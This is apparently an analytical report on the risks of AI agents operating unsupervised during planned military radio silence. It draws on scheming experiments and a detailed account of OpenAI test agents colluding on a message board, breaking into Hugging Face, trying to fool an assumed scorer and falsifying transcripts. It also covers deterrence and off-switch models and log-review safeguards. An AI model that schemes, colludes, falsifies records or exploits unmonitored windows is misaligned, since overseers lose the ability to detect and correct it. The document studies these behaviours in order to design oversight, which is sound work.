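|---|---|---|
| It thinks somebody is watching | Ordinary supervised work | An announced evaluation |
| It thinks nobody is watching | A silent platform on operations | An exercise that the agent thinks nobody will read |

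A model that misbehaves after reading that it is in an unmonitored test may do so because it expects nobody to see, or because it thinks nothing is at stake. Good behavior in a test may also be misleading, since the model may behave well because it has recognized the test. Commanders need to know how an agent behaves in a real situation when nobody is watching. Those conditions are the hardest to reproduce in a laboratory, because the situation is staged and the researchers read everything.

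### Agents in simulated companies

In June 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), the researchers placed leading models in simulated companies and gave them control of an email account. When put under enough pressure, the models chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or avoid being shut down.

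Those models are now more than a year old. The experiments are good evidence that capable models could act against their employers, but weaker evidence that a lack of supervision causes this, because the models faced pressure and an opportunity at the same time.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, similarly criticize earlier research on scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues goals that its users don't share. Tests from 2024 and 2025 used a few dozen scenarios at most, and each scenario mixed several possible causes of scheming. The University of Michigan team built 400 scenarios in which these causes can vary separately. Each gives the agent an ordinary task, such as a job for a software team, that it should be able to finish honestly. The researchers can then add a long-term goal, a threat of replacement, or hints about how to pursue the goal. They also vary whether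 anyone monitors the agent, and whether the monitoring covers only its actions or also its written reasoning.

The long-term goal had the largest effect, leading all five models to scheme frequently. Monitoring had mixed effects. In several closed models, whose parameters are private, scheming became more common when the monitoring covered only actions. Ruan and colleagues suggest that an agent may treat partial oversight as a constraint to plan around. The mention of monitoring could also have prompted the model to think about getting caught, and so about hiding.

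The absolute rates would be a poor guide to ordinary use, because the team kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in a first round, which included a long-term goal and a light hint. The models include OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, which are old by late-2026 standards. Human raters also gave the scenarios an average of only 2.70 out of 4 for whether the agent could complete its task, so some agents may have cheated because they could not complete the task honestly. These problems affect the comparison between monitoring conditions less, since the same scenarios appear in each.

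Knowing how an agent's goal affects its behavior is probably more useful to a commander than knowing how monitoring does. She can't watch the agent while it is out of contact, but she does decide whether to give it a broad, open-ended purpose or a task with a defined endpoint.

### Changing only the sentence about monitoring

An experiment can isolate the effect of monitoring only if nothing else in the instructions changes. The prompts in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026) differ in more than monitoring. The "watched" prompt tells a model that it is in a highly monitored public environment, where it talks to another AI. The "unwatched" prompt removes human oversight, but it also calls the model unrestricted and highly susceptible to the other AI's arguments about AI superiority. If the model then agrees to something harmful, the researchers can't tell whether the cause was the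 lack of oversight or the description of the model's character.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) uses four conditions. In two, the models read that people are observing, recording and evaluating their responses, and only one of these prompts names university researchers as the observers. In the third, the models read that nobody is observing them. In the fourth, they read that university researchers are the intended audience but aren't monitoring the session. This design separates writing for a reader from being observed, which most such experiments combine.

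The unobserved condition still has a flaw for this report's purposes. Its prompt describes the session as a closed sandbox, a computing environment cut off from outside systems, which implies both that nobody is watching and that the model's actions can't affect anything outside. Only the first would apply to a drone on a real mission.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found no clear effect of monitoring. The researchers gave models hints along with questions and counted how often the models acknowledged the hints in their reasoning. Models told that someone was observing their reasoning acknowledged the hints in 417 of 1,911 trials (21.8%), 1.1 percentage points more often than without the notice. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). If the trials were independent, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.7, which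 rules out a large effect in this setting.

The experiment measured disclosure rather than misconduct, but disclosure matters when investigators later review a period of silence. The result gives a commander little reason to expect that an agent will keep fuller records if she tells it that investigators will read them. When the researchers asked directly, models that had not received the notice confirmed 99.4% of the time that they had seen the hint. The paper concludes that they had deliberately left it out. This conclusion goes a little far, since a model can see a hint and not use it, or not consider it worth mentioning.

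These experiments don't support a simple rule that being watched determines whether an agent behaves well. A better test for military use would run an agent through the same realistic mission many times, changing only the line that gives the status of its communications link.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident involved real systems. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

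Agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

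OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the conduct of the agents involved as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual protections.

Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which they had not intended. In OpenAI's own tests, there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents with more time to work were more likely to join the board.

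### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of the board's first message, they had found an unintended way to produce correct answers. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that another model would check their transcripts (the records of their actions and reasoning) and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems held information about this check.

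OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents spent days trying to defeat a supervisor that didn't exist, when they could have submitted their answers and passed.

Other accounts describe the motive differently. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published before METR's findings, also reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. The two motives overlapped. METR had AI analysts classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They judged that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Asked to choose one main motive, they picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully.

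The agents believed a scorer would check their actions, so this is also a poor example of agents misbehaving because they thought nobody was watching. They put great effort into falsifying the record of those actions but showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, where many openly described the cheating. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people at all. Their behavior fits the suggestion in *SchemeArena* that agents may plan around partial monitoring, although there was no comparison group of agents that expected no check.

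The agents also knew they were taking a test, but the damage was real because the test environment was connected to outside systems. An agent that treats a live operation as an exercise could also cause real damage.

### Objections that stayed among the agents

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

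One agent, however, recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. An agent asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had found. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the email was never sent. The same group was breaking into a company's servers, so its members' limits were not reliable.

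No agent told a human, and METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

That is worrying for a commander who relies on one onboard agent to restrain another. The agents had a channel for objections and sometimes used it well, but most recipients had already joined in. On a silent vessel, two copies of the same model could talk each other into something a person outside the group would have refused.

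The agents also invented their own version of command by negation. One posted a risky proposal, said it would proceed unless another agent vetoed it, and went ahead after about 40 seconds without a reply. In another case, an agent announced a countdown before taking over a job from an agent that had stopped responding. Nobody objected, and the absent agent later returned and thanked it. The agents seem to have treated silence as consent, with little regard for whether anyone had read the proposal.

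### Nine days

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, a week after it ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

OpenAI had monitoring tools, records and staff on call throughout. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI's own chronology supports this:

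| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using such a board a month later |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
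| 5 July | An alert after an outage led responders to a serious compromise of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Investigators found the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

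On 17 July, OpenAI was therefore asking whether it was a victim of an attack that its own agents had carried out.

OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realize that the message board existed or what it meant. The responders on 27 June had already found it, but this fact, the most important one, didn't reach the people who decided whether to restart the tests. Similarly, several officers in 1945 each knew something about the missing Indianapolis.

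OpenAI's supervisors didn't stop the attack either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

The delay also let the problem spread to agents running on a different internal model. On 19 July, these agents found material that the earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. A ship's crew that switches off a misbehaving agent at the end of a radio silence would likewise have to check files, shared databases and other machines for anything the agent left behind before starting a new one.

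### The cost of reading the record

OpenAI kept most of the records, so investigators could reconstruct events afterwards. Reading them all was out of the question. At 30 seconds each, 70,000 messages and files would take:

70,000 × 30 seconds = 2,100,000 seconds ≈ 583 hours

That is more than 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, or about a week and a half for ten. Thirty seconds is a low estimate for reading a message that is full of abbreviations and makes sense only alongside a dozen others, and some of the files contain whole programs, which would take longer.

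METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The whole set would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work.

Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though the credits also covered other analysis. METR says it could not have done the work in that time without AI, but that the AI analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages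 in total, which the investigators could only partly check.

A single silent platform would produce much less, but its records could still outrun its reviewers. If *a* agents each take *r* actions an hour and a reviewer needs *s* seconds per action, then each hour of silence requires this many hours of reading:

a × r × s / 3,600

An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action needs three hours to check each hour of silence, or 18 hours for a six-hour silence. Reviewing eight such agents would take 144 hours, so one reviewer could never catch up if a battalion went silent every night.

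### Sampling and its blind spot

Reviewers can read a random sample instead. If a record contains *N* items, of which *k* are harmful, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one harmful item is approximately:

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

For 70,000 items at 30 seconds each, this gives:

| Harmful items in the record | Sample of 700 (about 6 hours) | Sample of 3,000 (25 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
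| 7 | 7% | 26% |
| 70 | 51% | 95% |
| 700 | 99.9% | Almost certain |

Reviewers can find repeated behavior efficiently by sampling an agent's records. A sample would quickly have shown that OpenAI's agents were cheating, since most of the messages were about that. But sampling is likely to miss a single serious act, such as one unauthorized release of a weapon. Reviewers should therefore read every record of certain actions, including firing, changing a boundary and altering a log, and sample the rest. This works only if the log labels those actions correctly.

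METR also checked whether its data were complete by picking 100 messages at random and searching its transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had gaps. Military investigators could run the same check by choosing events known from other sources, such as radar tracks or fuel use, and looking for them in the agent's log.

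### Automated review

Software can read everything, but it misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones. Suppose that 70 of the 70,000 items are harmful, and that a reviewing program catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 63 harmful items and about 699 harmless ones. A person could read all 762 in under six and a half hours, compared with 583 hours for the full set. But only about one flag in 12 would be correct, so a tired reviewer might start to dismiss them, and seven harmful items would go unflagged.

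METR's experience was broadly similar. Its search for agents that had considered telling a human returned ten results, some of them false alarms, and its search for falsified records missed several cases that the investigators found by other means.

A reviewer may also be less reliable when it runs on the same model as the agent it reviews. METR's AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the attackers, and METR found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no clear lies by its analysts but could not rule them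 out. A navy that used one model both to run a vessel and to review its logs would take the same risk.

An agent's records can be false. Agents in the Hugging Face incident developed ways to make their transcripts show one action while they carried out another, and METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but it acknowledges that more skillful falsification would have been harder to detect. To check what an agent did while its platform was out of contact, investigators would want a recorder the agent can't write to and a second source of evidence, such as the vehicle's own sensors.

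Outside investigators also depend on what the owner of the agents shows them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. The first message boards in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems were outside the scope of METR's investigation. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though METR says it disclosed any omission important to the conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. Armed forces would find that harder to accept, but an inspector from outside a unit's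 chain of command could do some of the same work.

### What applies to a silent platform

OpenAI's agents ran in data centers with working connections, so their supervisors could have read the transcripts at any time and stopped the runs as soon as they understood them. The supervisors of a submerged vessel can do neither. A silent platform is safer in other respects, however. A single vessel under emissions control has no crowd of other agents to join and no internet to search for credentials. Its agent would also presumably run on a model that its developers had prepared for release, with its safeguards on and a task other than hacking. The share of OpenAI's agents that joined the attack therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a military agent would misbehave.

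The circumstances that led to the attack are easier to imagine at sea or in the field. An order can become impossible to carry out when a bridge falls or a target moves, and a unit under radio silence can't ask for a new one. An agent trained to persist might then try methods its commander never considered, and a long silence would give it time to find them. Commanders can reduce this danger by ordering the agent to stop and wait if it can't complete the task by permitted means, and by making clear in the order that an honest report of failure is acceptable.

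Clear limits in the instructions may also help, and they don't require a communications link. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI reran the tests with the instructions and supporting software from its commercial coding product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. The tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. The company measured this itself, after it knew what to look for, and it changed the software along with the instructions. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven attackers out of 700, and in July a single agent found the credentials that let the others follow.

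The agents' failure to report is harder to interpret because they had no instruction to tell anyone about misconduct and no obvious way to do so. A military agent could have both, for instance a list of events it must report and a protected file where it records them until contact returns. Before the agent goes silent, testers can study whether it would use them by having another agent break the rules and checking what the first one records.

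## How a planned silence changes what an agent can do

Unlike OpenAI's agents, an agent on a vessel under emissions control would have a timetable showing when people would stop watching it, because its commanders would put the times in its orders. None of the cases so far combines a planned silence with a general-purpose AI agent, so judging the risk means comparing cases that each contain part of it.

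| Case | Who caused the silence | Who knew beforehand | How long it lasted | Could orders arrive? | What the silent party could do | What record remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US division, 1987 | Its own commanders | The whole division | 42 hours | Yes, by broadcast and at halts | Drive a fixed route | Accounts from crews and staff |
| USS Indianapolis, 1945 | A torpedo attack, which a reporting rule then hid | Ports knew that no arrival report would come | About 83 hours until a pilot saw survivors | No | Wait for rescue | Survivors' memories and headquarters files |
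| Weapon under Directive 3000.09 | Commander, enemy or fault | Depends on the cause | No set maximum | Not necessarily | Attack within limits of time and area | The directive requires no account of the silence |
| Unmanned vessel with Ethical Control orders (a design) | Commander or enemy | Planners, if they ordered it | Possibly days | Occasionally | Follow fixed branches | A proposed ledger of messages |
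| Ukrainian drone with lock-on | Usually Russian jamming | The pilot expects it but can't time it | Under two minutes | No | Steer into a chosen target | Video up to the loss of the link |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Its own side, which fitted no antenna | Its operators | The whole flight | No | Choose a target at a gas station | Unencrypted code |
| Scout AI's test | No reported silence | Not applicable | Not applicable | Apparently | Plan and carry out a strike | The software's own damage assessment, among others |
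| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Nobody: supervisors missed what they could have read | Nobody | Nine days from the start of the attack to its discovery | Yes | Use tools, stolen credentials and one another | Most transcripts, some of them false |

OpenAI's agents had by far the widest choice of actions, but their link worked throughout. In the actual planned silences, the silent party was a column of drivers or a drone that could do little except fly and explode.

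A working link doesn't guarantee that an agent will be stopped quickly. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) describes a case from the same year in which an agent in a monitored training environment reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network filter. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for two and a half hours. A planned silence should therefore be compared with supervision as it works in practice, including its delays.

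### Foreknowledge and discretion

An AI agent may have aims that its commanders don't share. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) treats this as a reliability problem, because an agent that successfully hides such aims won't dependably do its job even when soldiers use it correctly. A planned silence gives that agent a better opportunity to act on those aims than a broken link does.

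An agent can prepare for a planned silence because it knows in advance when the silence will start and end. Jamming, by contrast, starts when the enemy chooses and may end a minute later. An agent ordered to stay silent from 22:00 to 04:00 can behave perfectly until 22:00 and finish whatever it wants to hide before 04:00.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Google DeepMind's safety case, which argued that a model was safe because it was unable to scheme. The reviewers pointed out that a misaligned model with little awareness of its situation can still do harm if its surroundings supply the information or access it lacks. An EMCON schedule supplies that kind of information, since a model that could never have worked out when it was unsupervised can read the times in its orders.

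The agent's silence also looks like obedience, so nobody starts looking until a report is overdue.

Commanders may weaken oversight further by letting the agent decide when it is safe to transmit. They have good reason to, because the agent knows more about nearby threats than headquarters does. But enemy direction finders only receive signals, so if the agent stays silent and reports that one was nearby, headquarters can rarely prove otherwise.

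Suppose an honest agent has good reason to skip one reporting window in four. If the skips were independent, it would miss three in a row only 1.6% of the time, and a supervisor would be right to worry when it did. But an enemy unit near the agent at one window is probably still there at the next. If each skipped window makes the next skip 80% likely, an honest agent misses three in a row 16% of the time, so a dishonest agent could stay silent just as long without looking unusual.

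### A deterrence model

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI model and an auditor that checks its work. A simple version of the argument shows how much silence could matter.

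Let *m* be the chance that live monitoring catches a forbidden act, *r* the chance that later review catches it, and *P* the penalty. If the two checks are independent, the chance that at least one catches the act is:

d = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − r)

The penalty deters an act worth *g* to the agent if:

d × P > g

With *m* at 0.6, *r* at 0.3, a penalty of 10 and an act worth 5, all invented numbers, the results are:

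| | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Net value of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In contact | 72% | 7.2 | −2.2 |
| In silence | 30% | 3.0 | +2.0 |

The agent would hold back while in contact but go ahead during silence. The same is true for any act worth between 3 and 7.2. If an act is worth less than 3, the penalty deters the agent even during silence, and if it is worth more than 7.2, the agent goes ahead even while in contact.

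The model also puts a number on foreknowledge. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether anybody is watching and puts the chance at *q*. Its estimate of the chance of detection is then:

0.3 + 0.42q

This exceeds the 50% needed for deterrence once *q* is above about 0.48. For an agent that hasn't noticed jamming, *q* stays high and the penalty still deters it. Under an EMCON order, *q* is close to zero.

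The most doubtful assumption here is that penalties matter to the agent. Agarwal and colleagues use "penalties" to mean updates to a model's weights during training, and "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behavior more likely. They don't claim that the model thinks about rewards. An agent already at sea may not be in training. Its commanders could threaten to retrain it, replace it or take away its permissions, but nobody knows how far such a threat would affect its choices. A drone that destroys itself at the end of its flight can't be penalized afterward.

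Live monitoring can also work without penalties, because an operator who catches an act may be able to stop it. If she stops every act she catches, an agent indifferent to punishment gets an average of 2 from the act while in contact and 5 during silence. It would try in both cases but succeed much less often while she was watching.

The independence assumption affects the result less. If live monitoring already catches everything that review would catch, the chance of detection while the agent is in contact falls from 72% to 60%, which is still enough to deter the act.

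The assumption that later review catches a fixed 30% is shakier. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model firms and regulators and find that more automated detection can produce congestion instead of deterrence when people have to check what the software flags. Reviewers who face a week of logs after every silence may catch less than 30%.

### Why harsher penalties may not help

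With review at 30%, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 16.7 to deter the same act during the silence. The higher penalty might fail, because in Agarwal and colleagues' model the auditor also responds to incentives and has less reason to look when expecting good behavior.

At the model's equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its behavior, and the auditor checks with a probability equal to the agent's gain from misconduct divided by the gap between reward and punishment. If the gain is 5 and the gap is 10, the auditor checks half the time. If the designers double the gap to 20, the auditor checks only a quarter of the time. The agent behaves well just as often as before, because its rate of good conduct depends on what the auditor gains by catching misconduct and loses by checking or raising a false alarm.

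Agarwal and colleagues find that real training won't generally settle at this point, so they adjust both sides' rewards during training. In experiments with a small language model, this reduced false answers on programming tasks by up to 52%. This result is encouraging for training a program and its checker together, but the experiments didn't involve an agent that knew when its checker would be unavailable.

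Unlike commanders, developers can see everything that happens in a simulated silence, so they don't have to reproduce the field's 30% review rate. They shouldn't reproduce it, because penalizing only 30% of bad acts might teach the model that misconduct is worthwhile during a silence.

### Rehearsals that the agent can't recognize

Whether an agent behaves as well in an operation as it did in rehearsal depends on whether it can tell the two apart. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal who cannot punish an agent and can only test it before deciding whether to deploy it. A misaligned agent that knows which situations are tests behaves well in all of them and does what it likes afterwards, so the tests don't reveal that it is misaligned.

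One proposed remedy is to make the tests identical to the real task and erase the agent's memory between them. A misaligned agent then risks failing a test if it behaves badly, or missing its only real chance to misbehave if it behaves well.

Suppose an agent gains 3 by misbehaving in deployment, loses 1 by behaving well there, and gets nothing if the principal rejects it. The principal deploys it only if it behaves well in every test. With one test, the agent's best plan is to behave well 37.5% of the time, which is also its chance of passing. With ten tests, the best plan is to behave well 68% of the time, and the agent passes all ten only about 2% of the time. An agent that shares the principal's aims always passes.

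A navy could in this way run copies of a vessel's agent through many simulated silences. For an armed vessel, it would have to use the tests to reject bad agents, since the tests couldn't make them safe enough to use. If one bad act does 99 times as much harm as a good mission does good, the commander needs good behavior at least 99% of the time, but the agent in this example would rather stay in port than behave well more than 75% of the time.

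Simulations are also hard to disguise. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) shows that a misaligned AI's best policy is to comply whenever it sees proof of a test and defect whenever it sees proof of deployment. If it expects to see proof of deployment when deployed, the absence of that proof also suggests a test. An agent that knows how a real engine sounds after three days at sea could recognize a simulation by its clean sensor data. Chen and colleagues find that testing can still work when the agent has partial clues, provided that the principal can commit to a testing plan and runs enough tests.

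### The case that a planned silence is safer

A serious counterargument is that silence also limits what the agent can do. A lone vessel under EMCON lacks the internet connection and the many other agents that made the attack on Hugging Face possible. In the deterrence model, silence may therefore reduce *g* as well as *d*. If the worst act still available is worth 2 instead of 5, the expected penalty of 3 is enough to deter it, even with nobody watching.

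Silence also cuts an agent off from other agents it might collude with. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests that auditors check whether agents keep coordinating after part of their communications is disrupted or removed. Radio silence already creates that condition. It may also make secret messages easier to detect. McGovern notes that when friendly units transmit less, their receivers can pick out enemy emitters more easily. The same receivers could pick out an unmanned vessel transmitting without permission.

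Much military software has no aims, so the chance of getting caught doesn't affect what it does. It can still make errors, as when a tracker steers a drone into the wrong truck. For errors like that, a planned silence is usually better than a sudden one, because officers can choose the hour and the area and load current information just before contact ends.

Preparation helps with capable agents too. Commanders can rehearse a planned silence, write orders for it, restrict the agent beforehand and set a time for its next report. The 2nd Marine Division practiced moving under strict emission limits in a 2019 exercise in California, and McGovern reports that its units learned how those limits weakened their command and control. Commanders can't make these preparations once jamming has started. Jamming also tends to start close to the enemy, who may be feeding the agent false data at the same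 time. In an emergency, either the commander or the agent can break an ordered silence.

Experiments don't settle whether models behave differently when told about monitoring. Ruan and colleagues found mixed effects. *A testable framework for AI alignment* cites stronger evidence, but it concerns awareness of tests rather than of monitoring. In stress tests, Anthropic's Claude misbehaved more when it stated that a situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. In separate experiments, awareness of an evaluation reduced models' covert actions.

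A planned silence is safer than an unexpected one for most of the software that armed forces use today, but the case is weaker for a general-purpose agent on a large armed vessel. That agent knows when the silence is scheduled, and the silence cuts it off from the internet but not from the ship's weapons. Preparing for the silence could make up for this, but only if commanders actually do it.

### What the off-switch game proves

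An agent may have reason to act without its commander's approval even when the two want exactly the same thing, because each knows something the other doesn't. The deterrence model covers only the case where their goals conflict.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The human knows what she wants, but the robot is unsure of it. This uncertainty gives the robot good reason to wait, because if she switches it off, it learns that the action would have been a mistake.

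That result assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

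| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, partly because the human can then infer that any code she is asked about is modern. The assistant therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though it is perfectly loyal and she is perfectly rational.

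The same payoffs show what different kinds of silence would do. Garber and colleagues give the two middle values, and the others follow from the payoffs:

| Contact between the human and the assistant | Best average payoff | Does the assistant wait for her? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | No, because no answer could arrive |
| The assistant must always ask, with no other messages | 1 | Always |
| The assistant may ask when it chooses, with no other messages | 1.75 | Only with modern code |
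| The human tells the assistant the version | 2 | It never needs to |
| The assistant tells the human the code | 2 | It always can |

The last two rows illustrate a general result. If the human can pass on everything she has observed, there is a best policy in which the AI never waits for her. If the AI can pass on everything it has observed, there is a best policy in which it always waits.

Listening silence lets headquarters broadcast all it knows but forbids the agent to report what it sees. So even with a loyal agent, one-way communication favors letting the agent decide alone. This arrangement may be the best one if the agent's aims match its commander's, but it is the most dangerous one if they don't.

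Garber and colleagues also prove that extra communication never lowers the best achievable payoff but can make the AI defer less. In one constructed family of games, giving the AI one more message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Letting the human send fewer messages can also make the AI wait less. So a commander can't assume that a slightly better link will make an agent defer more. Garber and colleagues prove only that such games exist, and leave open how often real situations resemble them.

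Their model covers one decision and assumes shared goals, a rational human and no penalty for asking questions. Under EMCON, sending a question could draw artillery fire on the sender. *The Oversight Game* (2025) comes closer to this problem by studying when to use limited human oversight. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies oversight when only the AI knows how good its proposed action is and only the human knows what she values.

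According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent defers less to a human if it is overconfident, if the human's decisions are a poor guide to what she wants, or if it can get the information those decisions provide from another source. In the last case, the agent may prefer to disable its off switch, learn more and decide later. A vessel with good sensors of its own has such a source.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result requires an AI that is already trying to serve the human, and nobody has fully solved how to build one. It also repeats a requirement from earlier work that an AI keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when one would help. An agent can't meet that requirement while obeying an order not to transmit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes rewards meant to guarantee that an AI accepts correction in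 a version of Garber and colleagues' game, but even an AI guaranteed to accept correction can't follow a shutdown order that doesn't reach it.

### Safeguards and their military cost

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, in which a person can override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how the machine will perform. Silence removes most direct control. Six safeguards either restore a little direct control or reduce the need for it.

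| Safeguard | What it changes | Main military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the agent starts and ends the silence | The agent can't give itself more time unobserved | A report may go out at a dangerous moment |
| Receive-only recall | Headquarters can call the agent back | The enemy may jam or imitate the signal |
| A record that the agent can't alter | Later review catches more | Extra weight, and secrets aboard if the enemy captures it |
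| Narrower permissions | The worst available act does less harm | Missed targets |
| A person nearby | Somebody can watch and intervene | That person is in danger |
| Irregular contact times | The agent can't tell when somebody will look | Each transmission may reveal its position |

Engineers could put the transmitter under a separate controller that holds the schedule, so that the agent does not control the timing of silence. The agent could ask to break silence for a listed emergency but could not extend the silence on its own judgment. But a simple timer might transmit while an enemy drone is overhead, so planners could let the agent postpone a report once, for at most an hour. This would keep most of the tactical benefit while still limiting the silence.

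A receiver for recall orders costs little and emits almost nothing, so most platforms that can carry one should. The agent needs to treat a recall differently from a dead receiver, because a recall means that a person wants it to stop, while a dead receiver may mean only that the enemy is jamming. A recall can turn a vessel around, but it can't undo a missile launch. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency switches and attempts to undo an agent's actions may not work, particularly when the actions are irreversible.

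The protected record has the smallest tactical drawback of the safeguards, since a recorder doesn't transmit. To deter the act worth 5 in silence, it would have to raise review's success rate from 30% to more than 50%, and reviewers would need enough time to use it. One recorder may not be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when several agents plan together, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning, and that the reasoning an agent writes down may not match the strategy it follows. Investigators would need a record of every agent's actions and messages, timestamped by a common clock.

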